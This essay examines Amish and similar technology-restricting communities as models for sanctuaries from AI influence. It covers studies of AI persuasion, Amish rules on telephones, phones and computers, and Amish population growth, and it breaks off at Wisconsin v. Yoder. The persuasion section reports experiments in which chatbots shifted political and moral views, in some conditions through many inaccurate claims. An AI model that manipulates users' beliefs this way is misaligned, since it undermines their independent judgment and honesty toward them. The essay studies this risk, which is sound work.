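# Technology-Restricting Communities as Models for Sanctuaries from AI Influence

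## What these communities are and why AI makes them of interest

A technology-restricting community is a group that limits its members' use of technology by shared rules in order to protect a way of life. The Old Order Amish of North America are the best-known example. Ultra-Orthodox Jews, enclosed monasteries and a number of communal colonies also restrict technology, though by quite different means. Most of these communities' rules predate chatbots. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells a story from a New York Magazine article about Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old Amish man whose church bans smartphones. He had to look into an excavating machine for his employer and had no computer within reach, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone. OpenAI had opened the line in December 2024 (Brice, 2024, *OpenAI says it’s not using voice data or transcripts of calls*). His church's rules allowed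 the flip phone, which makes it a permitted channel: a device, service or contact that a community allows and through which outside influence can still arrive.

Such rules are meant to limit technology's influence on community life and do not reflect a dislike of machines. John, an Amish man near Lancaster, Pennsylvania, uses a computerised saw at work, and in a New York Times interview excerpted in Amish America's *NYT* he explained the ban on cars as a way of keeping his people together. Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, recalls Amish leaders telling her that new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose. The device itself hardly matters on the account of Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite, who told The Inquirer (2026) that the real goal is to live separately and take less influence from popular society. He said the internet has made this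 harder because everything is now tied together.

A sanctuary is a place or group set apart so that its members can live and think with little or no influence from AI. The Amish did not set out to build one, though a church that keeps out the internet may also keep out most AI. A sanctuary could also allow technologies that some of these communities restrict, such as cars and tractors. Still, anyone who wanted to build a sanctuary would have few other precedents. These groups have long practice at agreeing on limits, enforcing them and accepting the sacrifices they require. Chad Whitacre, who quit the software industry over AI, wrote in a letter quoted by Willison (2026) that people living apart preserve something the rest "may need again someday".

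### Why leaving morality to people may not be enough

The case for a sanctuary starts from an approach to AI safety called intent alignment. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an AI as intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Such a system can misjudge what the user wants and still count as aligned, and it needs no correct theory of ethics. Much of the appeal is that questions of value stay with people, so engineers do not have to settle moral philosophy before they build anything.

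The approach relies on people, not the AI, to do the moral reflection. Moral reflection means thinking, alone or with others, about what is right or valuable, in a way that can change one's mind. If people did much of this thinking in conversation with AI systems, and the conversations shifted their conclusions, an AI that faithfully did what they wanted would be serving wants that AI had helped to produce. People would still make the final decisions, but their judgment would no longer be an independent check.

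From here on, "AI persuasion" means any change that AI systems cause in people's beliefs or choices, whether or not anyone intended it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines it in much the same way, and one of its examples shows why the definition shouldn't depend on intention. In 2022 Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, used discriminatory language. He came away convinced that LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended.

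In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai makes the worry more precise by comparing people with machine-learning systems. These systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately chosen to produce a wrong answer. Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults, and even an aligned AI might trigger them. If a user sincerely asked for moral arguments, an assistant could produce one that is false but extremely convincing, without intending to deceive.

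Even people who raise this concern disagree about how serious it is. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the larger danger lies in a world that has solved alignment in a narrow sense but lacks the philosophical competence to stop persuasion from damaging how people reflect. The essay estimates the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of the size of more standard alignment failures. It also argues that humans evolved among other humans who wanted to manipulate them, so a short exchange with an untrusted stranger should not easily change how anyone acts. Its concern is prolonged contact. Friends and partners probably shape opinions far more than advertisements do, and the supply of personal attention has so far limited persuasion, a limit that AI companions, tutors and assistants remove.

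A group beyond AI's reach might keep some moral reflection independent of its influence. The group could still be wrong about nearly everything, but it would at least reach its views separately. If its members and the outside world came to agree on a moral question, their agreement would be a kind of evidence that two populations advised by the same few AI models could not provide.

### How far conversation with AI moves opinions

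The largest measurements concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue, and the statements covered 707 issues. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side in the average condition. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move them 15.9 points.

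Telling a model to load the conversation with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, whereas tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The persuasion seems to have come from the number of claims rather than their falsehood, since a model explicitly told to fabricate was no more persuasive. This makes manipulation hard to recognize by feel, because being given a lot of apparent evidence feels much like being given good reasons.

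*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had since been coached disappeared. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from writing more text faster, rather than from unusual insight into the listener. Listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

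Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later, though no detectable effect remained for the human persuaders.

The fading doesn't show that the effect would also wear off for people who live among AI systems. The participants had only one conversation on an issue, or a few on different issues. Someone who consults an assistant every day has the next conversation before the effect of the last has worn off, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Other limits suggest that the experiments may overstate the effect of everyday use. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys, and few people would spend fourteen minutes arguing about politics with a machine for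 its own sake. The models were also instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant.

Two smaller studies come closer to examining moral reflection. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 participants rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and both changes were still present two weeks later. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The sample is small, and both changes were towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift on a second measurement anyway. The comparison scenarios began near the middle, at 5.4,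 so their stability is weak evidence against such drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but the result needs repeating with more people.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is more troubling for the idea of leaving values to the user. It reports an experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to support the person's reasoning without recommending anything or advocating any value. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Those who had the conversation then gave more weight to personal interests relative to obligations to others, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but the difference had gone by the next task. An assistant that leaves the decision to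 the human, as intent alignment prescribes, can apparently still influence how the human weighs values while deciding.

Longer studies are only starting. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of people who discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model over four weeks. It was built because research on AI persuasion so often stops at a single exposure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 American adults for three weeks, with twelve advice sessions for those who had an AI, but it measured social outcomes, such as whether people came to prefer AI to humans for personal advice. Even these longer studies cover only three or four weeks of a person's life.

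Defences other than withdrawal are also possible. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief general warning before the conversation gives some protection. But the evidence on warnings is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which warnings failed to reduce the influence of a biased writing assistant. If simple measures do work well, the case for anything as demanding as a sanctuary is much weaker.

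### Attention, existing beliefs and the ability to revise them

People who talk about getting away from AI may want to protect different things, and a measure that protects one may not help another, or may even harm it.

Attention is the simplest case. Digital Journal's *Dumbphones offer Gen Z solution to 'AI fatigue'* (2026) describes Charlie Capp, a 23-year-old who uses a basic flip phone by choice. Such a phone can free up a good part of its owner's day. But it does not change what friends, colleagues and newspapers pass on to him, and Wengerd reached ChatGPT on a flip phone.

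Most technology-restricting communities aim to preserve existing beliefs. They want their children to hold the faith, and they judge a tool partly by whether it draws the young away. They have succeeded if the next generation still holds those beliefs, which is fairly easy to recognise.

The ability to revise beliefs well means changing one's mind when the reasons are good and keeping it when they are bad. A sanctuary for moral reflection would exist to preserve this ability, but protecting people's existing beliefs can destroy it. A settlement in 1800 whose members thought slavery permissible might have kept out every pamphlet and visitor that could unsettle them. No one would have manipulated them, but they would have remained wrong about slavery because they had shut out abolitionists along with propagandists. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a future version, in which parents who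 fear manipulation by someone else's AI let their children see only what matches the family's ideology. The essay's extreme case is a world of isolated ideological groups that cannot reflect together and make no moral progress.

A community in which nobody ever changes their mind may be well defended or merely closed, and a high rate of change could come from open inquiry or successful propaganda, so counting changed minds cannot distinguish between these explanations. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tries a better measure. It compares how people's opinions on policy proposals change after they talk to a chatbot with how opinions on the same proposals changed in Deliberative Polls, where ordinary citizens discuss proposals in an organised setting. The method depends on people who have deliberated without AI, and they may become harder to find.

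AI persuasion can correct people as well as mislead them, so a group that shuts all of it out also loses the corrections. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which long dialogues with a language model durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories.

### Six questions for each case

The communities in the following sections differ in religion, size, wealth and strictness, so the same six questions go to each of them.

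1. What does the group restrict? The rule may cover a device, a type of content, a place or a time of day, and a rule about devices can miss a new service that runs on an old one.
2. Who decides? It could be the whole congregation, a rabbi, an abbot or a founder. Whoever can keep an outside influence out can usually also keep out criticism of themselves.
3. What still gets in? Permitted channels include customers, doctors, relatives and visitors as well as telephones. A neighbour who repeats what a chatbot told him is one too.
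4. What pays for it? Every restricting community relies on a host society, the surrounding society whose laws, markets and protection it uses, and earning a living there can pull members back towards the tools they gave up.
5. Who can leave? Exit means a real ability to go, with the money, schooling and outside contacts that going requires. Retention, the share of children raised in a community who stay in it as adults, says little about conviction where exit is poor.
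6. Can the group change its mind? Most of these communities do revise their rules about tools. Whether members can also question the beliefs that the rules protect, and remain members while they do it, is a separate matter and much harder to observe from outside.

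## How Amish church districts decide on a new tool

Each Amish church district, a local congregation of usually a few dozen families, sets its own rules on technology, and no central body decides for all Amish. The United States has some 2,600 Amish churches, each making its own choices about hardware and software, according to Erik German's New York Magazine article, excerpted in QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026).

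A district's rules make up its Ordnung, and most of them are unwritten. Members review and reaffirm the Ordnung twice a year, at a council service before communion, according to Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules* (2024). Children absorb it at home by watching their parents, so adults know what it requires, though most would struggle to recite it. A few districts write theirs down. One in Stevensville, Montana, with fewer than a dozen households, permits electricity in the home, word processors without an internet connection, and basic cell phones where work requires them, but forbids owning or driving a car.

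### From a trial to a rule

A new tool often enters a district before any rule about it exists. Donald Kraybill, a scholar of Amish life, says in Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* that people try things first, and leaders then decide whether those things are acceptable.

Ems, in *Critical Making*, gives an example from her fieldwork in Indiana. About twenty years earlier, a businessman and minister she calls Noah, who was farming at the time, had put a gasoline engine on a corn picker. The approved way was to pick with horses and human labour. He picked his own corn and his brother-in-law's, and both men got into trouble. The next year, he said, everyone had an engine on their corn picker. His father admitted to having tried the same thing once, when everybody else husked corn by hand, but it didn't catch on. The different outcomes suggest that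 a trial's success depends largely on whether the neighbours are ready to copy it.

While some members try a tool, the others talk about it. Bishops, ministers and deacons are supposed to know how people feel, and according to Ems, they often have more influence through these public and private conversations than through formal procedure. Marcus Yoder, who directs an Amish and Mennonite heritage centre in Ohio, told WOSU (2024) that people ask what a change will do to church life, family structures and the community; how well the tool works is secondary.

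*Lindsay Ems, Virtually Amish* (White, 2023), a review of Ems's book, describes a more top-down process in which senior church officials debate the pros and cons, then ask members for their views on a proposal. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages, since some members may well have been using a tool for a while before the officials consider it. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) describes the last step. Leaders and members discuss the issue, and as they reach consensus they add the new position to the Ordnung. At the next council service, the whole district affirms it along with the older rules.

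A district may accept or reject a tool outright, but it often allows the tool only for certain uses. For *Amish Workarounds*, Ems (2014) interviewed Leon, a church leader in northern Indiana whose church had recently begun to allow photo identification. Many Amish object to photographs of people as graven images. But travel to Canada had come to require a passport, and Leon needed to go there for work, so the photograph counted as a work tool. He still firmly opposed hanging family pictures on the wall at home.

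The Amish sometimes fail to reach consensus. Ems, drawing on earlier research by a scholar named Cong, describes a dispute over kerosene refrigerators in a northern Indiana settlement in the 1980s. Most members wanted the refrigerators, but some church leaders did not. Many churches adopted them, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left for southern Michigan. Cong thought the majority stayed together because the refrigerators, which only people inside the house would see, did not affect the things by which people recognise the Amish, such as buggies, plain clothes and worship at home.

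### Why districts differ, and what happens to those who disobey

All Amish groups refuse car ownership, but they agree on much less beyond that. *In This Issue* (2016), the introduction to an issue of the Mennonite Quarterly Review, describes Christopher Petrovich's research on one such group, the Andy Weaver Amish. The group's identity took shape largely through its ministers' decisions about new technologies, most of which they refused. If refusing a tool helps show which group someone belongs to, two neighbouring districts can have reasons to differ that have little to do with the tool.

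Livelihood matters as well. A farmer can do without a computer for longer than a furniture maker whose dealers order online, and more and more Amish run businesses. Ben, a deli owner in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, told Michigan Public that he still kept his accounts with paper and pencil and would love to have accounting software. He planned to follow the advice that one should be neither the first in the neighbourhood to adopt a technology nor the last. (Somebody has to ignore the first half of that advice, or nothing would ever change.)

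One of Ems's informants said that some families had also left the northern Indiana settlement for smaller, more remote ones to live more "restrained" lives. Together with the departure for Michigan, this suggests that a fair amount of disagreement ends with people moving apart without either side persuading the other. Moving keeps the peace but leaves each district with fewer members who would argue the other side.

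As a result, churches can have very different rules. Some in Holmes County, Ohio, allow e-bikes. But Eli Yoder, who grew up Old Order Amish, told Richland Source that the elders and the bishop called off his baptism because they had caught him riding a bicycle.

Baptism matters because people who join the church vow to submit to the congregation and its Ordnung for life. Umble writes that they know breaking this vow can lead to excommunication and shunning. The vow reflects an ideal that the early Anabaptists, the forebears of the Amish, called Gelassenheit, which means yielding to God, the church, elders, parents and tradition. Teenagers who have not yet joined are not bound by the vow, so some districts tolerate their having phones that baptised adults would have to give up.

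Most breaches do not lead to excommunication. The Stevensville rules call for "patience, humility and admonition", and Amish America reports that leaders and members generally try to settle a conflict before they turn to discipline. Members can move to a district with looser rules, but their old church may shun them for leaving. Amish America's *1947* describes the case of Andrew J. Yoder, an Ohio man who left his church for a more liberal one because he wanted a car to take his invalid daughter to medical treatment. His old church excommunicated and shunned him, and he sued four ministers, claiming that the shunning had caused him economic hardship.

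### The telephone

The Amish in Lancaster County went from seeing the telephone as a novelty to forbidding it in about ten years. Lines had reached their settlement by 1900, and farmers in many parts of the country were building their own, sometimes using their barbed-wire fences. Umble quotes a local journalist who wrote that the telephone "renders a divine service" in sickness and emergencies. A tract circulated in the region granted that the telephone was handy for learning things quickly, but condemned such knowledge as worldly and called the telephone "a sinful network".

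Some Amish families at first installed telephones on party lines, where several households shared a wire and anyone on it could listen in. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* reproduces an Old Order man's account of two women who were talking about a third, who overheard them on her own telephone. The quarrel came before the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones that way, it would be better not to have them. Some members were willing to put theirs away, but others refused, and the church lost a fifth of its members in the division of 1910.

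It is unclear how much the telephone contributed to the split. The man who wrote the account supposed there were other issues, and the group that left, later known as the Beachy Amish, attributes the split more to its unwillingness to practise shunning. The Beachys then adopted tractors, electricity and cars, and the Old Order Amish see them as an example of what happens once worldliness creeps in.

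The Lancaster Ordnung has banned telephones in the home since 1910. Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* suggests the likely reasons were that telephones connected homes directly to the outside world, were too convenient, and encouraged gossip. It also cites Umble's argument that talking by telephone weakens the custom of visiting, through which the Amish maintain their shared standards.

The Old Order Mennonites of the same county, who share the Swiss Anabaptist origins of the Amish, decided differently. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones. In August 1905 he barred members from holding telephone-company stock but did not order them to give up their telephones. In 1907 his eldest and most conservative deacon pleaded with him to avoid a split. Martin gave way, and the ruling that followed banned telephones only for clergy. The Amish leaders also thought the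 telephone dangerous, but they accepted a division over it.

The Amish banned telephones in the home but let members make calls elsewhere. Neighbours now share telephones in small, outhouse-like buildings between the farmhouses, a compromise that LancasterHistory attributes to the demands of business. Members can still call a doctor or a customer, but nobody can ring a family at supper, and phoning a neighbour means walking down the lane, which takes about as much effort as visiting.

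The distance between telephones and homes has since shrunk in some places. Some bishops now allow telephones in workplaces, and a woman in Amish America's *Not An Outhouse* has one in her husband's wood shop, about 25 yards from the house. In northern Indiana, Ems saw a cell phone charger on top of a car battery on the floor beside a couple's bed.

### Devices with features taken out

When a ban would hurt business too much, the Amish and their suppliers often alter the device. One Indiana settlement that Ems visited sent out roughly 100 construction crews a day, and the crews needed to make calls. Many members already had cell phones, but several ministers wanted to get rid of them because private text messages could make an affair easier and smartphones could lead to pornography. The compromise was the black-box phone, a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the cellular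 network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It has no texting or internet. It is deliberately bulky so that nobody carries it around, and because the crew shares it, the others can hear what the caller says.

The Classic Word Processor does the same for office work. Allen Hoover, the Old Order Mennonite who described his community's goal as living separately, created it in 2005 for other plain people. It handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices. It is advertised as having no modem, phone port, internet connection, outside programs, sound, photographs or games. The ban on outside programs may matter as much as the lack of a connection, since an ordinary computer can do almost anything once its owner installs the right program.

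PcFreeMail lets a business exchange email without a computer. Customers write to an ordinary email address, and the service faxes their messages to the workshop. To reply, the owner writes the customer's email address at the top of a page and faxes it to the service, which emails it to the customer. The owner gets no web access and no private inbox, since messages arrive on paper where family and workers can read them. Daniel, a furniture maker, found that the service couldn't carry detailed drawings. He connected a printer in his office to his dealers' computers so that they could print their orders directly in his workshop.

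Ems found these products advertised in a trade paper, The Plain Communities Business Exchange, where an advertisement is a sign that a device is probably acceptable. She reads the designs as evidence that their users value inconvenience, which slows people down before they do something they shouldn't, as well as conversation that others can hear, shared ownership, and machines that stay in one place.

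Some alterations change only who owns the machine. Noah's construction company had underpriced its goods and lost $200,000, and it needed computers to track its stock. As a minister, Noah couldn't be seen to lead the change, so his partner Dan bought them. Dan's father, a bishop who worked at the company, told them they couldn't keep going like this. They then gave the computers, on a handshake, to an outside supplier with a Mennonite background, but the computers stayed on the employees' desks. Noah compared the arrangement to the rule on cars, which the Amish may hire but not own. He found it a bit silly and felt guilty using the computers. When Ems suggested that the guilt might be its purpose, he agreed this was possible.

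This restrains outside influence much less than the black-box phone does. Someone else's computer has all the functions of one's own, and any remaining limits depend on the user's conscience.

### Phones that the church forbids

Ems did three years of fieldwork and interviewed about 30 thought leaders, most of them in business or the ministry. She reports often speaking with people who owned a cell phone even though their church had a rule against it. Noah, a minister, had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems thinks such members are using some freedom they have to fit tools to their work, not exploiting loopholes, and that they settle the details in conversations with family and church that never enter the Ordnung. In *Virtually Amish*, Ems (2021) also argues that such decisions sustain a "social and cultural sanctuary" in which the Amish way of life can thrive.

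David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of American religion who reviewed her book in *Tech-savvy Amish* for Anabaptist World, is less charitable about the hidden phones. He writes that it is a little like hearing that his son respects his values because the boy breaks the rules only when his father isn't looking. He describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against cell phones and the internet but seldom stop business owners from using them, and the owners keep the devices limited, out of the way or in non-Amish hands. His better point is that a smartphone is easier to hide than a car. The social consequences of buying a car hold people back because others would see it, but a bishop who tells a member to put away a smartphone cannot know whether the man has merely hidden it.

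Weaver-Zercher seems right about enforcement, whatever the owners' motives are. The district can deliberate only about what members are willing to discuss in front of each other. If half the members have a device that nobody mentions, they will meet at the council service and reaffirm a rule that no longer describes how they live.

It is unclear how common this is. Ems worked in two Indiana settlements, and White regrets that she could interview no women and few, if any, young people. Anabaptist Historians' *Digital Mennonites* cites a survey by the anthropologist Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar of forty Old Order Amish women in Lancaster County. None had a smartphone, and only 8% had ever browsed the internet. The survey covered different people in a different place, so it does not contradict Ems, but it is a reason not to treat Indiana businessmen as typical.

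In another review, *Virtually Amish*, Nolt (2023) suggests following the same communities over time. A print-shop owner told Ems a story that hints at what such a study might find. About twenty years earlier, an Amish bishop had quit the local merchants' association because it put its members' names online. By the time of the interview, the bishop's own business had a website, which he could justify because he had a son who wasn't Amish. It is hard to tell from outside whether someone had given him a good reason to change or he had simply got used to the internet as his competitors took it up.

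### Chatbots in Holmes County

Generative AI has reached the Amish mainly through their businesses. Daniel Wengerd, a minister and business owner in Holmes County, helped his congregation decide to ban smartphones and social media and to allow flip phones, e-bikes, solar electricity and filtered internet access, according to QOSHE. Chatbots seem to have come in under the permission for filtered internet access. Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, which draws on German's article, reports that the men German met use AI to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets, and that none of them has a smartphone. Daniel's cousin Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, began using ChatGPT soon after its release, "more or less testing it", which is the usual form of the trial stage. He said he would have to close his business if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

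The internet stays almost entirely at work. Another cousin, John, 19, told German that he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, so "the times when I'm vulnerable it's not at my fingertips". The boundary is not perfect, since Daniel used ChatGPT to help with a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him.

Marcus Yoder estimated that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have access to the web and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. Amish America applies this estimate to a settlement of around 40,000, so fewer than 2,000 people, or under 5% of the settlement, would have tried it. That count would include people who have tried it once but don't use it daily.

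Yoder's figures are estimates from one well-placed man, and Amish America adds that they may not account for young people, some of whom have readier access to smartphones than adults do. The estimate is also based on people with web access, so it would miss anyone who had used ChatGPT only by telephone. That group may be tiny. An Amish reader commented under the article that she had never heard of the phone number.

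### Whether one tool at a time is too slow

In Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane admires Amish deliberation but thinks AI products come too fast, and with too little information about each, for a person or even a community to weigh them one by one. Companies would release newer products while the community was still discussing earlier ones.

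The telephone changed little in the decade that the Lancaster Amish took to decide about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by May 2026 a district would have held only about seven council services, while the models behind ChatGPT had changed many times. If a church had approved a chatbot one spring, the chatbot would have been rather different by the next. Leaders can act between councils, as Dan's father did, but he worked in the same building as the computers.

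The Amish method also assumes that people can try a tool and still judge it independently. That assumption is reasonable for an engine on a corn picker, but a chatbot might shift the views of the people testing it, including ministers, even if no one intended it. Nothing suggests that this has happened in Holmes County, but a trial that relies on their judgment would be a poor way to detect it.

Lane answers her own objection by pointing out that the Amish also refuse whole categories of tools, so they do not vet each one individually. They rejected car ownership long ago, which gave them room to work out when they might ride in a car. Refusing the power grid works similarly. Leon, who ran his furniture workshop on a diesel generator, told Ems that making one's own electricity gets the work done while keeping out the influences that might enter the home through television, radio and the internet.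 Living off the grid makes it harder for a household to use any appliance that needs constant power, including those invented after its church made the rule.

A district could treat AI the same way, refusing chatbots as a class and then allowing exceptions at its own pace. That would answer much of the objection, because a slow process does little harm if chatbots stay banned in the meantime. But the boundary would be hard to draw. A neighbour can see a power line or a car, yet the grid rule still has not kept out cell phones, which the Amish charge from the same rooftop solar panels as their buggy lights. AI is harder to see because it comes inside things a business already has permission to use, such as an email program or a supplier's website. Lane's own example is a rule about an activity, namely whether AI belongs in schooling at all. A church might likewise forbid members to consult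 a machine about faith or marriage. Such a rule would cover the matters the church cares about most, but it would depend almost wholly on members' honesty.

### Rules about devices and a service that arrives by voice

Lewis Wengerd's call to ChatGPT from his flip phone shows a different weakness, because he made it while obeying his church's ban on smartphones. Once OpenAI opened the telephone line, members could reach a chatbot from any permitted phone without buying or altering anything. The usual process starts when somebody notices a neighbour with a new device, and in this case there was none. The same call could be made from the shared hut or the black-box phone. Haredi communities, which have their own approved phones, face the same problem.

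The old restrictions still tend to keep such conversations short. Few people would stand in a hut for an hour to discuss their beliefs with a machine, and a man on a black-box phone has his whole crew listening. If the danger comes mainly from prolonged, private contact, as *Risks from AI persuasion* argues, then a rule that allows the call may still prevent most of the harm. A telephone also limits a model to the speed of speech. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it was limited to human typing speed and message length. Speech is faster than typing, however, and nobody has run that comparison by telephone.

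The flip phone offers less of this protection, because it fits in a pocket and works in a bedroom. To restore the protection, a church would have to make a rule about whom members may talk to. Such a rule would not be foreign to the Amish, whose leaders turned against the telephone in 1910 because of what two women had said on it. But those leaders learned of the conversation because a third woman was on the line, and nobody else is on the line when a member calls a chatbot from a private phone.

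## Why the Amish keep growing, and what reaches them from outside

The Amish population keeps growing despite hidden phones and borrowed computers. North America had about 421,200 Amish adults and children in June 2026, 10,245 more than a year earlier, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* from Elizabethtown College's Young Center. That total includes the groups that travel by horse and buggy but not related groups that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish. There were 200 church districts in 1951, according to the centre's *Population Growth*, and there are now 3,285.

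The Young Center estimates that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, but its own counts show slightly slower growth. The population has grown by an average of 3.2% a year since 2017, which would double it in 22 years. At the latest year's rate of 2.5%, doubling would take 28 years, but one slow year may be noise because the centre builds its estimates from almanacs, newsletters and local informants.

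The Amish keep growing mainly because they have many children and most of those children stay. Demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average, against 1.5 for American women generally, and that about 85% of people born Amish remain. Hardly any of the growth comes from converts. Amish America's *Study* reports that Anderson and fellow demographer Stephanie Thiehoff searched 71 church directories covering about 90% of the Amish and found 154 people who had joined from outside in nearly a century, many of whom later left.

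### The arithmetic of growth

A group's growth from one generation to the next equals the number of children per couple, divided by two, times retention. The division by two is there because each couple's children have two parents to replace. For six children and 85% retention:

6 ÷ 2 × 0.85 = 2.55

So 100 Amish adults would have 255 successors. If a generation lasts about 30 years, the population would grow by 3.2% a year, the same as the Young Center's average since 2017. Thirty years is plausible because Amish women marry at around 21 and keep having children into their late thirties. The formula leaves out converts and children who die young, but neither seems to make much difference.

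For two children per couple and the same retention:

2 ÷ 2 × 0.85 = 0.85

This group would lose 15% of its members each generation and shrink to about 61% of its original size after three. Couples would need an average of 2.35 children to keep its size constant. The Amish are very good at keeping their children in the community, but if their families were small, that would only slow the decline. A sanctuary whose members had families of ordinary American size would have to recruit outsiders, which the Amish have almost no experience doing.

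Stricter Amish groups do better on both parts of the formula. *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* counted how many children women aged 45 and over had had, and *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives retention for three of the same groups in Ohio in 2005. The last column below combines the two sets of figures, which come from different samples, so it is only approximate.

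| Group, from least to most strict | Births per woman | Retention | Growth per generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Order | 5.76 | 60% | 1.73 |
| Old Order | 6.09 | 86% | 2.62 |
| Andy Weaver | 7.79 | 97% | 3.78 |

The Swartzentruber Amish, who are stricter still, averaged 10.42 births in the Holmes County fertility study. Birth control may explain part of the gap. In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) compared how births to married women decline with age to the pattern in populations that do not limit births. People who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish homes, and lived on farms without a telephone showed no sign of limiting births, while the broader Amish samples showed modest signs of it.

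After two generations at the rates in the table, 100 New Order adults would have about 300 successors and 100 Andy Weaver adults about 1,430, so the Amish as a whole would become stricter even if nobody changed their views.

It is harder to say how much strictness itself helps keep young people in the church. The Washington Examiner's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports a similar gap, with under 6% leaving the more traditional groups and about half leaving the most progressive. But it also notes that conservative Amish tend to live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant. Leaving a New Order church is often a much smaller change, since there may be a Mennonite church nearby that has a similar faith and allows cars. Some of the difference in retention is probably due to how hard it is to leave.

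### Reasons to stay, and what leaving costs

The Amish baptise adults, usually in their late teens or early twenties. A young person who leaves before baptism breaks no vow, but someone who leaves afterwards faces excommunication and shunning. Typically, members may still speak to a shunned person and help in an emergency, but they will not eat at the same table, ride in the person's car or take goods from their hand. A shunned person who confesses and returns can regain full membership. Stone and colleagues note that the practice varies widely between affiliations.

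This makes leaving harder for people who change their minds late. A man who stops believing at 18 can leave and still come home for dinner, but if he reaches the same conclusion at 35, after more reading and experience, he may lose his place at his parents' table. Young people also have reason to decide early, because the church marries only baptised members.

Language, school and work are further barriers. Children speak Pennsylvania Dutch at home and learn English mainly at school. The dialect seems to keep outsiders away. Amish America reports that 24 of the 154 converts belonged to a small network of churches in Maine that worship in English. It is less clear that the dialect keeps members in, since Amish adults generally speak English too.

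Most Amish children attend Amish schools. Hostetler and Huntington (1971), in *Children in Amish Society*, sum up the goals of this education as humility and simple living. Formal schooling ends at the eighth grade, at about 14, so a person who leaves has no high-school diploma, though a young carpenter or metalworker has a marketable trade. Many Amish work for relatives, and church members share large hospital bills and rebuild one another's barns. Someone who quits the church may have to find a new employer and buy health insurance at the same time.

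None of this proves that people stay unwillingly. A community where forty neighbours turn up after a fire has a lot to offer. Leaving is also often less of a break than shunning suggests, since Anderson says that even those who leave tend to stay close to Amish communities. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* cites Steven Nolt, the Young Center's director, as saying that retention has risen over the past hundred years. Perhaps Amish life has become more attractive by comparison, or perhaps leaving has become harder because the gap between an eighth-grade education and the requirements of an ordinary American job has grown. Retention figures cannot separate the two explanations.

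### The exemptions that make it possible

The Amish can legally end school early in the United States because of the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Three fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, had refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A county court fined them five dollars each. John Hostetler, the sociologist who co-wrote *Children in Amish Society*, testified for them.

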